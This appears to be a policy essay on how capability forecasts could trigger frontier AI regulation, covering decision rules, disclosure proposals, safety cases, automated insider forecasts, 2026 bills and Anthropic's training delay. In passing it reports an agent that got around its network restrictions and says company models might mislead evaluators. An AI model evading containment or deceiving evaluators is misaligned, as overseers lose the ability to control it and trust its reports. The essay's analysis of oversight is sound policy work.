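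Suppose a forecaster says 2% when the true probability is 20%. Based on the forecast, the safeguards would avert an expected loss of $20 million, less than the $50 million they cost, so the regulator does not require them. They would have averted an expected loss of $200 million, so leaving them out makes society $150 million worse off on average. The tenfold error changes the decision because the break-even probability of 5% is between 2% and 20%. If the forecast had been 8% and the true probability 80%, the regulator would have required the safeguards either way.

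The table applies the rule to three measures, using invented figures. It assumes that notice prevents 1% of the loss, only by giving officials time to prepare, and that a halt is needed only if safeguards can't be ready in time.

| Measure | Cost | Loss averted | Break-even probability | Decision at 2% | Decision at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the government | $0.1 million | $10 million | 1% | Require | Require |
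| Safeguards | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% | Don't require | Require |
| Halt to training | $500 million | $1 billion | 50% | Don't halt | Don't halt |

Overestimates are the main danger with a halt. If a forecaster said 60% and the true probability was 20%, the regulator would impose a cost of $500 million to avert an expected $200 million in harm. A needless notice wastes at most $100,000. Regulators can therefore demand notice based on very rough forecasts, but they need much better ones to stop a training run.

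A range can show whether further testing is worthwhile. If 2% and 20% are equally likely to be right, the average is 11% and the regulator should require the safeguards. But a test that could determine which is right would be worth up to $15 million, because there is a 50% chance that the right figure is 2%, in which case requiring the safeguards would waste $30 million. The size of the loss is also uncertain. If *L* is $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the threshold for requiring safeguards drops to 0.5%, and if it is $100 million, the threshold rises to 50%.

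### Declaring plans and assumptions

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, as appropriate, and to share with governments details they could not publish. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could share before a run begins. Much of it is planning information: start and end dates, expected compute, the location of the chips, security measures, and who will test the model and for how long. The company would also describe its training data, including how much of it is biological sequence data. It would state the capability level it expects and whether the model will approach a risk threshold, which current laws seldom require.

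Dates alone would help testers free up staff and cybersecurity agencies prepare their responses. Officials can also check the figures against one another. In the earlier example, 50,000 chips needed about 42 days to perform 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company had declared a run of ten days, its chips could have performed only about 1.7 × 10²⁵, and an official would know to question the declaration. Capability forecasts are much harder to check this way, because models trained with the same compute can have very different capabilities. Belfield accepts that surprises will happen, and therefore also wants companies to explain how they will watch for them during training.

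Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would make developers explain why anyone should believe their forecasts. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, they list assumptions behind the usual method of testing for precursory skills. A developer must assume, for example, that:

- it has thought of every important way a future model could cause harm;
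- the skills it tests for really do have to appear before the dangerous ones;
- the gap in compute between the two is wide enough for its tests to catch the first before the second arrives;
- it is tracking everything that improves its models, including data and algorithms.

Developers would publish their assumptions and justifications where that is safe, and outside experts would review them. Regulators could halt development if the evidence suggested that future systems would be dangerous before adequate security was ready, or if a developer failed to justify its assumptions.

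Barnett and Thiergart think that several of these assumptions can't be justified at present. Nobody has a method for predicting the compute gap, for instance, or even whether there will be one. They are more hopeful about misuse by people, where experts can study what an attacker would need, than about AI systems acting on their own. Applied strictly today, their rule would probably stop frontier development altogether. Stopping it could still be right if the potential loss is large enough, but the decision would then depend mostly on the size of the loss, and better forecasting would change little for some time. A milder rule would require the list of assumptions without the automatic halt, so regulators would at least learn which assumption to check first.

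### A safety case for a model that doesn't exist yet

Safety cases are structured arguments that come from industries where failures can kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

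Before training, a developer could argue that the planned model will not be capable of serious harm. This argument is only as reliable as the capability forecast behind it. Alternatively, the developer could assume that the model will be dangerous and argue that its security and monitoring will contain it. The developer can start on this second argument without a capability forecast, but the safeguards cost more, and the developer has to show that they would work against a model stronger than any it has tested them on.

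OpenAI put its largest reinforcement-learning run on hold in August 2026. This was closer to the second approach, because the hold depended on new safeguards rather than a published forecast. The agent that got around its network restrictions in September showed that arguments based on containment can also fail.

A developer could combine forecasting with testing by forecasting only part of the training run at a time. It might argue that the model will not reach a cyber capability threshold in the first quarter of training, then pause to test a checkpoint before arguing the same for the next quarter. Short-range forecasts have been more accurate, and the regulator would make several decisions instead of one. The developer would still need to protect the weights well enough for the strongest model that might plausibly exist at the next checkpoint.

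### Automated forecasts from inside the company

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Abaluck (2026) proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every frontier company's code, training runs and research notes. The models would continually estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. If the probability got too high, the company would have to pause frontier development. It could resume after a human audit, if the forecast risk of resuming had fallen.

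Each forecast would have to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. In Abaluck's example, forecasters would assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. They would then give the probability that at least a million people worldwide die by June 2029 in an incident that access to GPT-7 substantially contributed to.

Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check how well forecasts of them are calibrated. Abaluck would instead test the forecasters on questions that can be resolved more often, such as release dates, security incidents and the scores of unreleased models. This would show whether inside information improves their forecasts, but the 2022 forecasting tournament gives little reason to expect that forecasters who are accurate on such questions would also be accurate about catastrophes.

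The AI forecasters may also not be good enough yet. Abaluck found that the best models had become about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters. Until the models catch up, Abaluck would use human superforecasters as well. The company's own models might also try to mislead the evaluators. Abaluck would use evaluators from different sources and hide from companies which ones are in use, but does not expect this to prevent all concealment by models.

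The proposal doesn't set a trigger probability, although Abaluck says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. The proposal suggests that the regulator might act on the highest of several separate risks, which could miss a large combined risk. Four independent risks of 3% each would all stay below a 5% trigger, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 11%.

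Abaluck also acknowledges that calculating *L* for the decision rule requires a figure for how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk. A forecast that disaster is likely if a company continues doesn't provide that figure.

### What the bills of 2026 would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer than any other bill to requiring a capability forecast. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The spending threshold spares start-ups, according to Obernolte's office, and companies can check whether they meet it without predicting anything.

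The framework must explain how the developer uses a third party to assess the risk that its thresholds "will be exceeded". That wording refers to the future, but the clause doesn't require a probability, a date, or an assessment before training. A developer could probably satisfy it with a third-party assessment of a finished model.

Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test resembles the decision rule above but can give a different answer. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $100 billion and its expected catastrophic losses are $10 billion. The model would pass the test without a $50 million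 safeguard that could remove most of those losses, whereas the decision rule would require the safeguard.

A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy. The bill contains no similar penalty for false alarms, so verifiers may become too cautious. However, the developer chooses and hires the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient.

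King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. Verifiers propose their own methods, so one could require forecasts before training and score them later. The compute threshold is less flexible because officials may raise it but not lower it, even if better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous.

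The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says that large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of "imminent" includes impending risks, so the Secretary might sometimes have to act on a short-range forecast.

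*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Trahan's office said the bill would bring state frontier safety laws under federal control. That could give regulators less warning, because California's law covers developers that intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, while the federal bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that.

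Other federal proposals depend less on forecasts. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework calls for independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable care, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish how reasonable care would be defined, so it is unclear whether it would include forecasting.

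OpenAI wants national rules based on capability. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for shared standards on when to slow or stop development, but does not ask companies to forecast what their models will do. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

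### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's delay

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulators to step in earlier. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined five principles for legislation. The first would require companies to assess risks before they start training a frontier model and again before they use it internally. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that these assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security. A company could describe its security without predicting what the model will do, but it could hardly judge whether that security is sufficient without such a prediction.

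Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the other regulatory proposals. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit companies, and independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Authorities could block training or deployment if a model lacked the safeguards required for its capability level. To block a training run before it starts, they would need a forecast of the level the model will reach.

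The remaining principle is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The authorities could extend it. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each new model. Applying this rule requires only measuring the finished model. But if a company would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, and all work on the next one had to wait, each generation would take a third to a half longer.

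Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait. During those 14 days, it may use the new model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe for internal use. The company is also delaying pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks, until January, while continuing small-scale research. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Mathur also reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

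If the safeguards aren't good enough in January, Anthropic plans to extend the delay. That is a sensible way to act without a reliable capability forecast, but Anthropic has not published the probability that the next model will cross a threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether a six-week delay is too short or unnecessary.

The table shows what each of the main proposals would require anyone to predict.

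| Proposal | Forecast required? | Of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Yes, before training | Compute, dates and capability level |
| Barnett and Thiergart | Yes, where safety depends on what future models can do | Capability, with the assumptions defended |
| Safety case before training | Only if the case relies on the model's limits | Capability |
| Abaluck | Yes, continuously | Probability of specific disasters |
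| FRONTIER Act | Partly, with no set method or date | Risk of exceeding the developer's thresholds |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | — |
| Cantwell | No | — |
| Amodei, assessment before training | Implied | Risks of the planned model |
| Amodei, waiting period | No | — |

### When an honest forecast costs money

A developer that has to pay for safeguards if it forecasts a 20% risk has a good reason to forecast 4% instead. Abaluck expects some companies to hide information to avoid a shutdown, and would punish deliberate concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train models and, in some cases, prosecution. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that companies can't easily game. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own.

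Scoring forecasts helps, but the Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster has nothing else to gain from the forecast. A fine based on the score would have to be enormous to offset such a gain. If the true probability is 20%, reporting just under 5% worsens the expected score by about (0.20 − 0.05)², or 0.0225. If the lower forecast saves the forecaster $50 million, the regulator would have to charge about $2.2 billion per point of Brier score to outweigh the saving.

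A long record of forecasts would be more useful. Suppose a developer gives each of 20 independent events a 4% chance, and four of them happen. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of four or more happening would be under 1%. A regulator could then reasonably stop trusting the developer's figures, or adjust them upwards. But it might take years to collect 20 forecasts about frontier models, and forecasts about the same model are not independent.

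Regulators can also get the forecast from someone who doesn't pay for the safeguards, and ask the developer only for the data. When the developer makes the forecast, asking for a range and the reasons behind it makes a deliberately low forecast easier to spot, because the company would have to leave out unfavourable small-scale results as well as choose a low number. A very wide range is of little use to a regulator, so narrow ranges that turn out to contain the answer should score higher.

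### Trade secrets and false alarms

NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the auditing and data-sharing rules in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the rules could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk. Belfield takes the concern seriously. A company that knew a rival's compute and training dates could estimate the rival's costs and change its own release plans, and a description of the training data could reveal sources that others don't have.

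He would publish only what the public benefit justifies and give the rest to governments. For example, a company might say publicly that its security meets its commitments, and tell only the government which of RAND's levels it has reached. He also argues the paperwork would take little work, since companies already have this information. Abaluck's evaluators need far more access, so they would run in a sealed environment that outputs only probabilities and confidential records for the regulator. These arrangements may be difficult in practice. Mowshowitz reports that companies have let in embedded evaluators but not given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

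False alarms could reduce support for the rules. If a regulator acts whenever a dangerous capability has a 5% probability of appearing, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the capability will fail to appear 19 times out of 20. There is a 60% chance that ten alarms in a row will be false. Companies could start to see the requirement as a burden with no benefit and do the minimum to comply.

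The regulator can reduce this danger by publishing the probability when it acts, so that nobody mistakes a 5% warning for a prediction that the event will happen. It should also prefer safeguards that remain useful if the model turns out to be harmless. A secure data centre can protect the next model, for example, whereas time lost to a needless halt can't be recovered. If the loss really is 20 times the cost, the regulator shouldn't raise the trigger to avoid embarrassment.

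### Waiting for measured capability or actual harm

Some critics would rather base regulation on what a model has been shown to do. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, objects that Amodei's plan to block models depends on capability measures still in development. He says nobody can enforce the thresholds until those measures exist. He also suspects AI companies of proposing barriers they would define themselves, to protect their business from cheaper Chinese competitors.

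The enforcement objection is a good argument against blocking a training run based on a forecast alone. It applies much less to requirements to give notice or secure model weights, which a regulator can impose without knowing exactly where a threshold lies. Abaluck replies that measured capabilities may be poor proxies for danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change that nobody was measuring.

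Acting only after harm occurs would avoid the measurement problem. President Trump said in September that the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Ya Libnan. Courts could also make companies pay for damage. Amodei would keep companies liable if they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI regulations, but doesn't think liability is enough by itself. A company can't compensate people for a loss much larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

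Acting only on measured capability can also be expensive. Suppose a company waits for test results before building $50 million of safeguards, and holds a dangerous model back for a year while it builds them. If that year costs the company $1 billion, building the safeguards in advance is cheaper whenever the model has more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. This assumes that nobody steals the model during the year.
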